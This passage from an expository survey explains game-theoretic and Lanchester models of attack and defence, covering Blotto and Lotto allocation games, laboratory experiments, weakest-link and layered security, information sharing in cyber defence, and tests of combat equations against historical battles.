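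Paarporn and Marden consider General Lotto an accurate approximation to Colonel Blotto for ten or more sites. At ten sites, the two games agree exactly if the weaker side has more than a fifth of the stronger side's budget. But an attacker with 10 units against a defender with 100 wins half a site on average in General Lotto and none in Colonel Blotto. The approximation is therefore poor for very unequal sides unless there are many more sites.

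### How people play the game

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, tested both rules on 128 students at Purdue University. In each pair, one player had 200 tokens and the other had 120, and each divided their own tokens among eight boxes. Everyone played 15 rounds under each rule. In half the sessions, players were randomly assigned a new opponent every round, and in the other half they kept the same one. After each round, both players saw how the other had divided the tokens.

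| | Predicted tokens per box, weaker player | Predicted share of boxes | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest-bid rule** | None 40% of the time, otherwise random, 0 to 50 | 30% | 29% |
| **Lottery rule** | 15 | 37.5% | 36% |

The shares match well, but they are a weak test under the highest-bid rule. Against a stronger player who follows the equilibrium, the weaker player gets the same expected result from any division that spends all 120 tokens and puts no more than 50 in a box. The average could therefore match even if the weaker players chose their divisions badly.

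The way players divided their budgets is better evidence. Under the highest-bid rule, weaker players often left boxes empty, stronger players spread varying amounts over all eight, and only 0.5 per cent of all the amounts exceeded 50. However, these patterns come from pooling everyone's choices, and pooled choices can look random even if each player repeats one fixed division that differs from other players'.

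Players also departed clearly from the theory. Under the highest-bid rule, they chose very low and moderately high amounts more often than predicted. Under the lottery rule, fewer than half of the stronger players' amounts were exactly 25, and little more than a third of the weaker players' were exactly 15. Those proportions hardly changed between the first five rounds and the last five, although the amounts became less scattered. Players also put more tokens in the first four boxes than in the last four, although they had no strategic reason to.

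The most revealing departure was players' tendency to repeat their allocations. Under the highest-bid rule, stronger players who met a new opponent each round left the amount in a box unchanged 52 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for those with a fixed opponent. For weaker players, the figures were 36 and 24 per cent. Players facing new opponents also tended to put more into a box they had just won, which Chowdhury and colleagues call the "hot box" effect. This effect disappeared when opponents stayed the same.

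Players who repeated the same amounts earned no less against changing opponents, who could not learn the pattern, but players who varied their amounts earned more against a fixed opponent. People therefore randomised better when an opponent could punish predictable choices. A defender who meets a different attacker each time may well fall into habits, which an attacker who has studied her past allocations could exploit.

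### When unspent units keep their value

The basic game gives both sides a reason to spend everything. Roberson and Kvasov (2008), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, let each side keep what it does not commit. Suppose a site is worth *v* units to both sides. The weaker side then commits *W* or *nv*/2, whichever is smaller. If that amount is *W*′, the stronger side commits *S* or √(*nvW*′/2), whichever is smaller. As long as *W*′ is more than 2/*n* of the stronger side's commitment, the two then play the original game as if these amounts were their budgets. In the standard example this gives:

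| Value of a site, in units | Defender commits | Attacker commits | Sites the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40 or more** | 100 | 50 | 2.5 |
| **20** | 71 | 50 | 3.5 |
| **10** | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| **8** | 40 on average | 40 on average | 5 |

The defender's larger budget has its full effect only if a site is worth at least 40 units. If a site is worth 20, she prefers to lose one more site on average and keep 29 units for other purposes. If it is worth 10 or less, her extra budget makes no difference and the attacker wins half the sites. Under the lottery rule, she would commit her whole budget only if a site were worth at least 45, according to Kovenock and Roberson's formulas.

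An analyst who compares only total budgets will overrate a rich defender who has many other uses for the money. The basic Blotto game suits forces that already exist and have nothing else to do, such as guards on a shift.

### When one side does not know the other's budget

Both sides know both budgets in the standard example. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty*, solved the General Lotto game for a side whose budget may be high or low and an opponent who knows only the odds. Suppose the defender has 100 units and the attacker's budget averages 50:

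| Attacker's budget | Sites he wins if she knows only the odds | Sites he wins if she learns his budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Always 50** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **140 one time in four, otherwise 20** | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| **200 one time in four, otherwise nothing** | 1.9 | 1.9 |

In the second case, secrecy helps him a little, because she has to use one plan against both a strong and a weak attacker. In the third case, secrecy does not help him, because she always prepares for an attacker with 200 units and is no worse off for it when he has none.

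Paarporn and colleagues proved that a side with an uncertain budget never does better than it would with a steady, known budget of the same average size. If the budget is equally likely to be high or low, the side does just as well provided the low budget is at least a third of the high one. Bluffing about strength therefore cannot replace a reliable supply of units, at least when units have no other use.

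Paarporn and colleagues also considered a commander who assigns forces to two subordinates on separate fronts, each facing a different opponent. The opponents know the odds of each assignment, but not which one the commander has chosen. With fixed budgets, the commander does no better by assigning forces at random than by assigning them openly. But if both sides pay for every unit and the opponents decide how many to buy, random assignment can raise the commander's payoff as much as fourfold.

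### Placing units in advance

Some defences have to be in place long before an attack, which gives an attacker time to study them. *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of antivirus software, whose abilities are well known, and contrasts it with intrusion sensors that the defender can keep moving. In the paper's model, one side first places some units in full view and cannot move them. Both sides then divide their mobile units in secret, and the placed units count towards the total at their site. The first side does best when it places its fixed units in proportion to the value of the sites.

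In the General Lotto version of the standard example, the defender's 100 units give these results against an attacker with 50 mobile units:

| Defender's units | Sites she holds |
|---|---|
| **100 mobile** | 7.5 |
| **50 mobile, 50 placed in advance** | 7.3 |
| **100 placed in advance** | 5 |

The defender would need 200 placed units to hold 7.5 sites with placed units alone. Paarporn and colleagues conclude that mobile units are at least twice as effective as placed ones. The ratio is higher, and has no upper limit, for a defender with fewer units than the attacker, because placed units alone are useless to her until they outnumber the attacker's whole force.

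Comparing only mobile units with only placed ones understates the value of placed units in a mixture. The defender loses only 0.2 sites by placing half her units in advance, because the attacker still has to guess where the other half are. Even a modest discount can therefore make placed units worth buying. If they cost half as much as mobile ones, a defender with enough money for 100 mobile units should spend two-thirds of it on 133 placed units and the rest on 33 mobile ones, which lets her hold 8.1 sites.

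A poorer defender needs a larger discount on placed units to justify buying them. If she could afford only 50 mobile units against an attacker with 100, she should buy placed units only if they cost less than half as much as mobile ones. She should keep some units mobile whatever the discount.

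## When one successful attack is enough

In the Blotto and Lotto games, an attacker who takes one site gains only that site, but in some other contests taking one site wins the whole contest. A single breach in a ring of dykes floods the whole island, and one failed component can shut down a power grid. As a familiar saying goes, the attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time. The IRA gave a well-known version in 1984, after its bomb in Brighton killed five people but missed the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. "We only have to be lucky once, you have to be lucky always", it warned, according to the Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated ‘Real IRA’ needs to ‘get lucky’ only once*.

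A defender has a weakest-link objective if she wins only by holding every site. The attacker then has a best-shot objective, which means that he wins by taking any one of them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer coined both terms in 1983. The sites have no separate values here, and taking a second site gains the attacker nothing. If site *i* holds with probability *p*_i and luck at each site is independent, the defender wins with probability

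*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_n

and the attacker wins the rest of the time.

### The standard example with a weakest link

Under the lottery rule, both sides should still spread their units evenly. The defender has 10 units at each site against the attacker's 5, so each site holds with probability 2/3. All ten hold with probability (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 per cent, even though she has twice his resources. She would need 697 units, almost 14 times his budget, for an even chance of holding all ten sites.

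She still keeps 6.7 sites on average, as she did when each site counted separately. Only the definition of winning has changed, and small changes in that definition matter a great deal. Kovenock and Roberson describe a general class of objectives in which a side wins once it has taken some critical number of sites. If both sides keep spreading their units evenly, the attacker's chances are:

| Sites the attacker must take | Chance that he wins |
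|---|---|
| **1** | 98.3% |
| **2** | 89.6% |
| **3** | 70.1% |
| **4** | 44.1% |
| **5** | 21.3% |
| **10** | 0.002% |

A defender who can survive the loss of three sites is therefore more likely to win than to lose.

These figures assume that the outcome at each site is independent of the others. If all ten sites ran the same software with the same hidden flaw, attacks on them would tend to succeed or fail together, and an evenly spread attack would succeed closer to one time in three. The attacker would then do better by sending all 50 units to one site, where the attack would succeed five times in six.

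Paarporn and Marden show that, under the highest-bid rule with average budgets, a weakest-link defender does as well as she would in an ordinary General Lotto game if the attacker's budget were *n* times as large. In the standard example, the attacker's 50 units count as 500, and the defender holds all ten sites 10 per cent of the time. The attacker sends a random amount between 0 and 100 units to one random site. The defender leaves every site empty four times in five, and otherwise puts the same random amount, up to 100 units, on each of the ten.

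Few real defenders could follow that plan, because it uses 500 units on average whenever she defends at all. If she could never use more than 100 units and the attacker never more than 50, the attacker could send 25 to each of two random sites. She could match that at no more than four of the ten sites, so she would hold both attacked sites at most 13 per cent of the time.

### When the defender gives up

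Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied the same contest under the lottery rule without budgets, so each side chooses how much effort to spend on the prize. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1, and winning is worth *V*_d to the defender and *V*_a to the attacker. If the defender always defends, each site holds with probability *p* = *V*_d/(*V*_d + *V*_a), and her expected winnings are *V*_d*p*^n. Her total spending in equilibrium is *n*(1 − *p*) times those winnings, so she breaks even when *n*(1 − *p*) = 1, or *V*_d = (*n* − 1)*V*_a.

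If she values the prize less than that, she defends with probability *V*_d/((*n* − 1)*V*_a) and otherwise surrenders without spending anything. As in a single contest under the lottery rule, always surrendering is not an equilibrium. Clark and Konrad found that even if the defence has an advantage at each site, her payoff is still zero when there are enough sites.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, solved the game under the highest-bid rule. With ten sites and a prize worth 100 to each side, the two rules give:

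| | Lottery rule | Highest-bid rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's units** | 0.4 at every site | Random, 0 to 10, at one random site |
| **How often the defender gives up** | 89% | 90% |
| **Her units otherwise** | 3.5 at every site | The same random amount, 0 to 10, at every site |
| **Chance that all ten hold** | 3.9% | 5% |
| **Value to her at which she never gives up** | 9 times his | 10 times his |

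The defender's prospects are nearly the same under both rules, but the attacker behaves differently. Under the lottery rule, each site gives the attacker another independent chance and his first units at a site are the most productive, so he attacks every site. Under the highest-bid rule, the defender can put the same amount at every site. An attack too small to succeed at one site would then fail at any other, and after one success no further attack is needed. Kovenock and Roberson proved that the attacker strikes at most one site in every equilibrium of this game.

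If the defender values the prize more than ten times as highly as the attacker does, she always defends and he sometimes doesn't attack. If she values it 20 times as highly, he attacks only half the time and she wins 75 per cent of the time. The saying leaves out the possibility that the attacker won't attack, because it is only about how many successes each side needs and not about the cost of an attempt.

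### An experiment with four targets

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested both sets of predictions on 96 Purdue undergraduates. They also proved that Clark and Konrad's equilibrium is the only one, so there is only one prediction for the lottery rule. Each pair of students contested four boxes. Holding all four was worth 200 tokens to the defender, and winning at least one was worth 40 or 80 to the attacker. Players lost whatever they committed. Each student played 20 rounds at each attacker value, half as attacker and half as defender, with a new random opponent every round. The instructions never mentioned attack or defence.

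| | Lottery, prize 40 | Lottery, prize 80 | Highest bid, prize 40 | Highest bid, prize 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boxes the attacker should contest** | 4 | 4 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| **Attackers contesting at most one** | 54% | 51% | 89% | 81% |
| **Defenders covering all four, predicted** | 100% | 83% | 100% | 63% |
| **Defenders covering all four, actual** | 92% | 84% | 87% | 62% |
| **Attacker's wins, predicted** | 52% | 74% | 40% | 69% |
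| **Attacker's wins, actual** | 51% | 68% | 33% | 68% |

Defenders' choices between defending everything and defending nothing were close to what the theory predicts. Attackers followed the theory only under the highest-bid rule. Under the lottery rule, it predicts that they will contest all four boxes every time, but they did so in only 24 per cent of rounds at the lower prize and 32 per cent at the higher one. Both sides also overspent, by 21 to 47 per cent under the lottery rule and roughly 10 to 22 per cent under the highest-bid rule.

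Kovenock and colleagues suggest that players who need one box naturally concentrate on one box. If so, the theory's apparent success under the highest-bid rule is also less convincing, because people who concentrate under any rule will seem to play perfectly when concentrating is correct.

It is less clear that attackers lost much by concentrating on one box. Kovenock and colleagues excluded attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount and matched the rest against randomly chosen defenders. At the lower prize, those who contested one box earned an average of 3.8 tokens, against 6.7 for those who contested all four. With the heavy spenders included, the averages were 2.8 and 3.1, and at the higher prize those who contested one box did slightly better. Contesting every box is better in theory, but it also seems to lead people to overspend.

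A defender facing attackers like these students has better odds than in equilibrium. In the standard example under the lottery rule, an attacker who sends all 50 units to one site wins 83 per cent of the time, compared with 98.3 per cent in equilibrium. The defender's chance of holding every site therefore rises tenfold, to 17 per cent.

### Layers that the attacker must breach in turn

The saying assumes that the sites stand side by side. If they stand one behind another, like the walls of a castle, the attacker has to breach all of them. Under the lottery rule, with the budgets of the standard example, the attacker gets through ten layers with probability (1/3)^10, or one in 59,049. Under the highest-bid rule with average budgets, the probability is 2.5 per cent.

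Most real systems combine the two arrangements. Kovenock and Roberson measure the defender's exposure by counting 1 for each site whose loss alone would lose her the contest, and 1/*k* for each group of *k* sites that must all fall. Ten sites with one layer each have an exposure of 10, and adding a second layer that must also fall to each site cuts this to 5. With a prize worth 100 to both sides, the defender then gives up 80 per cent of the time instead of 90, and her chance of winning doubles to 10 per cent. When she does defend, she guards only one randomly chosen layer at each site, while the attacker must attack both layers of the site he strikes.

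Spare routes also help the defender. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who has to keep only one of several paths open, for example to deliver messages or supplies. Suppose the ten sites form two separate paths of five. If both sides spread their units evenly under the lottery rule, at least one path stays open 25 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent when every site has to hold.

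Extra layers and backup routes add protection only to the extent that they fail independently. If one stolen administrator password opens all ten layers, they protect no better than one layer would.

### Detection before the goal

The saying also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. A burglar who sets off an alarm may not get another try. If an intruder needs ten steps to reach his goal and each carries a 10 per cent risk of discovery, he finishes unnoticed only 35 per cent of the time. If the defender can stop him once she notices him, the intruder is the one who has to succeed every time.

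*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models an intruder who faces both layered barriers and alternative routes. Every attempt takes time, repeated failures do not make success more likely and eventually lock him out, and he can switch routes whenever he likes. His payoff is e^(−*λT*), where *T* is the time he takes to reach the target and *λ* sets how fast the prize loses value. The same expression gives his chance of arriving undetected if *λ* is the rate at which the defender catches intruders. The defender divides delay among the barriers, and the total is fixed because more delay would also burden legitimate users.

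One of their examples shows how the attacker's advantage can return inside a layered system. Suppose the defender catches intruders at a rate of one per hour. A slow door always opens but takes two and a half hours, so an intruder gets through it undetected 8 per cent of the time. Another door takes one hour and leads to 20 inner doors, each of which allows a single six-minute attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success. If there were only one inner door, the intruder would do better to take the slow door. With 20, he does better to go through the outer door and try the inner doors in turn, which gives him an 18 per cent chance of success. He has to spend the hour on the outer door only once, and he needs to open only one of the 20 inner doors.

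A defender who assumes that the intruder will commit to one route in advance would overlook his ability to switch routes when an attempt fails. Tan and colleagues proved that the intruder's best plan is to score each available barrier and always try the one with the highest score, updating the scores as attempts fail. They can calculate the scores quickly even when the number of possible plans is enormous, so the defender can choose her delays against the best intruder rather than an approximation.

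### Defences that cover several targets

In the standard example, each of the defender's units protects only one site. Some defences protect every site at once, as a command centre or a weapons system might. If all 100 of her units counted at every site, the chance of all ten sites holding under the lottery rule would rise from 1.7 to 61 per cent. Under the highest-bid rule with hard budgets, the attacker could not win any site with 50 units.

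Other defences are flexible without being shared. Staff who can handle either fraudulent emails or malicious software still have to spend each hour on one of them. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, model a defender with several kinds of resource, each with its own effectiveness against each type of attack. The attacker has a separate budget for each type, and one success of any type is enough. If *Y*_i is his budget for type *i* and *z*_i is her effective defence against it, she should divide her resources to make

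*A* = *Y*₁/*z*₁ + *Y*₂/*z*₂ + …

as small as possible. She then holds out with probability 1 − *A*/2 if *A* is at most 1, and 1/(2*A*) otherwise.

Suppose the attacker has 3 units for the first type of attack and 1 for the second. The defender has 2 specialist units that work only against the first type and 6 units that work against the second. Her chance of holding out is 30 per cent. If the 6 units also work against the first type at 80 per cent effectiveness, she should move about half of them there, which raises her chance to 49 per cent. Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn found that flexibility helps most when specialists are scarce and the attacker's budget is concentrated on the type of attack they are meant to stop. They proved that the formula is exact for two types of attack and that, for more types, the defender can guarantee herself at least the chance it gives. In a numerical test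 with five types, they found no meaningful gap between that guarantee and the most she could hope for.

Information is easier to share than staff, because a warning used at one site remains available at the others. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds a model around this property for two sides investing in AI tools to attack and defend computer systems. The chance of a breach at one attack surface, meaning one place where an intruder could get in, is

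*q* = *q*₀*h* ÷ [*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *δds*)]

Here *q*₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests, *h* is how much the attacker's investment multiplies his strength, *d* is the defender's investment and *s* is the amount of information her systems can process. The effectiveness of her investment, *δ*, falls as the attacker invests, because he studies her defences and works around them. If *q*₀ is 20 per cent and *δds* is 3, the chance of a breach is 5.9 per cent. It rises to 11 per cent if the attacker doubles his strength, and to 17 per cent if he also halves *δ*. Lowering *δ* helps him only if the defender has invested, so her spending can increase his return on investment.

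With *N* surfaces, Bono's most cautious case divides the defender's capacity to process information equally among them. Sharing restores some of it. If a fraction *γ* of what she learns at one surface is useful at the others, each surface has the benefit of

(*s*/*N*) × [1 + *γ*(*N* − 1)]

When *γ* = 1, this equals *s* for any number of surfaces. Bono measures the balance between the sides by dividing the effect of a little more attack investment by the effect of a little more defence investment. At the outset, without sharing, this ratio is ten times as high with ten surfaces as with one. It is 1.8 times as high with half sharing and the same with full sharing.

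That result concerns the value of the next unit of investment. The total risk still grows with every surface, as the numbers above show if *h* and *δ* stay at their starting values:

| | Breach at a given surface | Breach at one or more |
|---|---|---|
| **One surface** | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| **Ten surfaces, full sharing** | 5.9% | 45% |
| **Ten surfaces, half sharing** | 8.6% | 59% |
| **Ten surfaces, no sharing** | 16% | 83% |
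| **Ten surfaces, no defence** | 20% | 89% |

Full sharing therefore stops the defence from being diluted, but the weakest-link problem remains. The main model also treats *γ* as given and free, so it doesn't show how much a defender should spend on sharing.

The benefit of sharing also depends on the type of attack. In an extension, Bono lets the attacker choose between a complex campaign across several surfaces and a simple attack on one. The simple attack leaves few traces elsewhere for the defender to connect, so good sharing pushes the attacker towards it. This is a serious limitation if attackers tend to strike a single target, as the students in the experiment did. Sharing also can't prevent the initial compromise when an intruder arrives through a trusted supplier, although it can help the defender catch him afterwards.

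Bono also argues that organisations spend too much on their own defences and too little on sharing information. When a firm strengthens its own systems, some attackers move to other firms, so part of its gain is a loss for them. Sharing warnings helps everyone, but the firm that shares them receives only part of the benefit. Bono calls this a conjecture because he bases it on standard reasoning about public goods and has not derived it from a game with many defenders.

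## Modelling forces that wear each other down

Contest success functions turn effort into a chance of winning in one step. In a battle, however, the two forces destroy each other gradually, and every unit lost changes the odds for those that remain. Frederick Lanchester's equations, which a Russian, M. Osipov, worked out independently at about the same time, model these losses from moment to moment. They predict who wins if both sides fight to the end, and how much of the winning force survives.

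### Two kinds of fighting

In *Aircraft in Warfare*, Lanchester (1916) argued that a swordsman in an ancient battle mostly fought the man in front of him, so massing twice as many men at one point did not bring twice as many swords into use. In a modern battle, riflemen could all shoot at the same few enemies.

Let *x* be the number of defending units still fighting and *y* the number of attacking ones. With aimed fire, each defending unit destroys *a* attackers an hour and each attacking unit destroys *b* defenders:

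d*x*/d*t* = −*by* and d*y*/d*t* = −*ax*

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves *ax* d*x* = *by* d*y*. Adding up the losses since the start, when the numbers were *x*₀ and *y*₀, gives

*a*(*x*₀² − *x*²) = *b*(*y*₀² − *y*²)

So *ax*² − *by*² stays the same throughout the battle, and the side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers wins. This is the square law. In the standard example, with equally effective units, the defender starts with 100² = 10,000 and the attacker with 50² = 2,500. When his last unit has gone, she has √7,500, or about 87. If each unit destroys a tenth of an enemy unit an hour, the battle runs as follows:

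| Hours | Defending units | Attacking units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |
| **2** | 92 | 31 | 3.0 |
| **4** | 88 | 13 | 6.7 |
| **5.5** | 87 | 0 | |

Her advantage grows because each attacker she destroys stops shooting at her.

Duels work differently. The number of duels under way equals the size of the smaller force, and the spare members of the larger force wait their turn. Both sides therefore lose units at rates that depend on the same number. Unaimed fire has the same effect. If each side fires into an area where it believes the enemy to be, its hits depend on how many guns it has and on how many targets are there:

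d*x*/d*t* = −*bxy* and d*y*/d*t* = −*axy*

Division now gives *a*(*x*₀ − *x*) = *b*(*y*₀ − *y*), which is the linear law. With equally effective units, the attacker's 50 destroy 50 of the defender's 100, leaving her with 50.

An attacker outnumbered two to one needs units twice as effective as the defender's to draw level under the linear law, and four times as effective under the square law. With aimed fire, two defenders shoot at each attacker, so he lasts half as long and has to destroy both of them in that time. Lanchester applied the same reasoning to a machine gun that does the work of 16 rifles. Under the square law, it takes 250 machine-gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen, whereas dividing 1,000 by 16 gives about 63.

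An attacker whose units are three times as effective as the defender's would win under one law and lose under the other, so each side has a reason to seek the kind of fighting that suits it. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners, each as effective as 16 riflemen, against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, where both sides fire into an area, the machine-gunners count as 1,600 riflemen and win. If the riflemen get close enough to aim, they win even if they lose half their number on the way, because their strength is then 600², or 360,000, against 16 × 100², or 160,000, for the machine-gunners.

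### Dividing a force

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2006) shows that, under the square law, dividing a force into *N* equal parts that the enemy fights one after another divides its fighting strength by *N*. An attacker with 50 units is therefore evenly matched with a defender's 100 units if it can catch them in four groups of 25, since 4 × 25² = 50².

The ten sites of the standard example are worse for her. Under the square law, with 10 units at each site, her strength is 10 × 10² = 1,000 against his 2,500. If he moves all 50 units from site to site, he destroys every garrison and still has 39 units. Under the linear law he loses 10 units at each site, so he has 10 left after the fourth, and they and the fifth garrison destroy each other. Both results assume that she cannot send help between sites and that walls give the garrisons no advantage. Concentrating her units would not help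 under the linear law, because each of them destroys one of his wherever it fights.

Lanchester's lesson for the Royal Navy was that a country that splits its battle fleet into two equal parts needs about 40 per cent more ships to be as safe as with a single fleet. He also analysed the plan that Nelson wrote before Trafalgar, which assumed 40 British ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. If the whole fleets had simply fought each other, their strengths under the square law would have been 1,600 (40 squared) for the British and 2,116 (46 squared) for the enemy. Nelson meant to send 32 ships against the rear 23 while the other eight delayed the rest. By the square law, about 22 of the 32 would survive to meet the other 23 enemy ships, which the eight would already have damaged.

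Dividing a force does no harm if the opposing force divides in the same way. MacKay points out that two simultaneous battles of 50 against 25 end exactly as one battle of 100 against 50 does.

### Hiding, intelligence and terrain

Guerrillas can often see their enemies without being seen. Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, represented an ambush by giving each side a different equation. The ambushers aim, while the regular soldiers fire into the area where they think the ambushers are:

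d*x*/d*t* = −*by* and d*y*/d*t* = −*axy*

Here *x* is the number of regulars and *y* the number of ambushers. The ambushers win if *b*/*a* is greater than *x*₀²/(2*y*₀). In an example in *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, ten ambushers face 100 regulars, and being hidden makes each ambusher a thousand times as effective. The ambushers win, and half of them survive.

Atkinson, Kress and MacKay (2021), in *Targeting, Deployment and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements*, restated the model so that *a* and *b* are both rates of aimed fire, which makes the advantage easier to judge. Suppose the defender knows the 50 positions where the attacker's units started but cannot tell which of them still hold a live unit. She wastes more and more fire on units that are already dead, so the attacker's units need to be only twice as effective as hers for an even fight, instead of four times. If he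 hides the 50 among 100 possible positions, his units need only be as effective as hers.

Intelligence takes some of this advantage away. Kress and MacKay had earlier modelled a side that directs part of its fire at live targets and spreads the rest over all the original positions. With the budgets of the standard example, their formula gives:

| Share of her fire directed only at live attackers | Effectiveness he needs to draw level |
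|---|---|
| **None** | 2.0 times hers |
| **25%** | 2.8 |
| **50%** | 3.3 |
| **75%** | 3.7 |
| **All** | 4.0 |

The first improvements in her intelligence help her most. But even perfect intelligence only restores the square law, so it is worth much less to a side that is badly outnumbered.

Poor intelligence can also enlarge the enemy force when insurgents live among civilians. In a 2009 model by Kress and Roberto Szechtman, government fire that misses the insurgents hits civilians, which brings the insurgents recruits. They found that force alone could contain the insurgency but not end it, even under assumptions that favoured the government. *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents* (Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman, 2010) models insurgents who hold several strongholds. The government has to divide its troops among the strongholds with imperfect intelligence about each, and the insurgents may foresee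 its best plan and prepare for it. The model combines Lanchester's equations with the allocation problem of the Blotto game, except that one side moves first.

Terrain can keep a large force from using its numbers. Atkinson and colleagues describe a fight at Ein-A-Tinna in Lebanon in 1982, where about six Syrian tanks faced an Israeli battalion of 30 on a winding mountain road. Only the leading Israeli tank could fire. The Israeli commander withdrew after the Syrians had hit three tanks in turn. In open country, under the square law, the Syrian tanks would have had to be 25 times as effective as the Israeli ones to match the battalion. By the researchers' equations, the figure on that road was about 1.6. If both sides' tanks were equally good, the battalion could have won by pressing on, but it would have lost about 18 tanks.

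### Tests against real battles

J. H. Engel published an early test of the square law in 1954, using the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. Daily strength records existed for the Americans but not for the Japanese. Engel assumed that the Japanese started with 21,500 men and had none left after 36 days, and he added the American landings of 54,000, 6,000 and 13,000 troops to the equations. The equations fit best when each Japanese soldier caused 0.054 American casualties a day and each American caused 0.011 Japanese casualties a day. With these rates, the calculated American strength closely followed the recorded strength. This shows that the square law can describe the battle, but it is weak evidence that the law could have predicted it, since Engel took both rates from the battle itself and had daily figures for only one side.

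Jerome Bracken had daily figures for both sides in the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45, and in 1995 used a more general pair of equations to let the data choose between the laws:

d*x*/d*t* = −*bx*^*q* *y*^*p* and d*y*/d*t* = −*ax*^*p* *y*^*q*

These equations give the square law when *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, and the linear law when both equal 1. In general, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times its numbers raised to the power 1 + *p* − *q*. Bracken's best fits were close to the linear law. Ronald Fricker later used data from the whole campaign, including air sorties, and found that neither law fitted.

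In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes examined a wide range of exponents for the Ardennes and for Kursk, the 1943 tank battle. Many very different pairs fitted about equally well, but none fitted well. This largely explains why earlier researchers disagreed. When many pairs fit about equally well, a small change in method can greatly change which pair fits best.

This is partly because armies seldom shrink much during the recorded period. If a force falls from 100 units to 90, the damage it does should fall by 10 per cent if *p* is 1 and by 5 per cent if *p* is a half. Weather, pauses and new attacks change daily losses by far more than that. MacKay adds that accurate figures are hard to collect in a battle chaotic enough to suit the square law, and that good records are more likely to come from a series of small engagements.

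Researchers also have to decide how to count a mixed force. A tank with the firepower of 30 soldiers is still only one target. For a force of 1,000 troops and 20 such tanks, MacKay's formula therefore squares the true number of units, 1,020, and multiplies the result by their average effectiveness, which gives a fighting strength of about 1.63 million. Some analysts instead count each tank as 30 soldiers, making 1,600 units. Squaring that number gives 2.56 million, which is 57% higher.

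MacKay cites an analysis of many battles that put *p* at 0.45 and *q* at 0.75. With these values, fighting strength depends on numbers to the power 0.7, so a force outnumbered two to one needs to be only 1.6 times as effective to draw level. A side's losses also depend more on its own numbers than on the enemy's, which is inconsistent with both of Lanchester's laws. (Hwang's exponents, also estimated from battles, are not comparable because they describe the chance of winning, not the rate of loss.) O'Neil (2018), in *Technology and Naval War*, likewise reports that very few land battles fit the square law and that the linear law fits slightly better. O'Neil blames the assumption that armies can usually concentrate their fire, not the mathematics, which is sound.

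Lanchester expected the square law to work best in the air, where machines can attack from every direction. Horwood, MacKay and Price tested the law against several air campaigns and found that air combat did not follow it. Instead, they found a consistent difference between attack and defence, which the symmetrical equations cannot produce.

Planners still reason from the square law. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* discusses a RAND analysis of an air war in which China's opponent has a 27-to-1 advantage in quality, and concludes that numbers would probably matter more than technical quality. A force can offset a 27-to-1 disadvantage in quality with 5.2 times as many aircraft under the square law, but needs 27 times as many under the linear law. If Horwood and colleagues are right, neither figure is a safe basis for buying aircraft.

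Combat simulations also use the equations to calculate losses. *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) calls this calculation one of the most critical parts of any combat model. The evidence better supports a more modest use. MacKay says that teachers of tactics value the equations for making officers think about the conditions of a fight, such as who can see whom and how many units can fire. The equations help in comparing two plans under stated conditions, but not in forecasting casualties.

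### Replacements and production

The basic equations give neither side any new units after the battle starts. Bellany added replacements to the square law in 1999, in a model that *War Duration* sets out. Each side has a ceiling *K*, the largest force it can keep at the front, and in each month it makes up a fraction *ρ* of the gap between its ceiling and its present force:

d*x*/d*t* = *ρ*_x(*K*_x − *x*) − *by*

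d*y*/d*t* = *ρ*_y(*K*_y − *y*) − *ax*

The war settles into a stalemate if *ρ*_x*K*_x > *bK*_y, *ρ*_y*K*_y > *aK*_x and *ρ*_x*ρ*_y > *ab*. The first two conditions mean that either side, starting with nobody at the front, could send troops faster than a full-strength enemy destroyed them.

Suppose the defender can field at most 100 units and the attacker at most 50. Each unit destroys a tenth of an enemy unit a month, and each side replaces 30 per cent of its shortfall each month. Without replacements, an attacking force that started at full strength against a full-strength defender would last five and a half months. With them, the forces settle at about 94 defending units and 19 attacking ones, and stay there as long as the attacker can replace 9.4 units a month and the defender 1.9.

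The way to break this stalemate is to attack the enemy's supply. If the defender bombs the attacker's factories and railways until he can make up only 15 per cent of the gap, his 19 units disappear in just under six months. The attacker, though smaller, can win in the same way if he instead cuts the defender's rate to 4 per cent, but she takes about 6.7 years to run out of units.

Bellany argued that the major wars of the twentieth century tended to last longer than at least one side had expected because stalemate was their normal state. Bellany attributed the shortness of the Falklands war of 1982 to distance, which made it hard for either side to send replacements. Bellany also used the model to explain why air forces and missiles came to be aimed at supply and industry. *War Duration* comments that other readers might not have drawn the same conclusions from the two equations. The equations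 show that replacement rates can outweigh an advantage at the front, but they assume fixed rates, when a government at war can usually raise production by diverting resources from other uses.

### Choosing targets round by round

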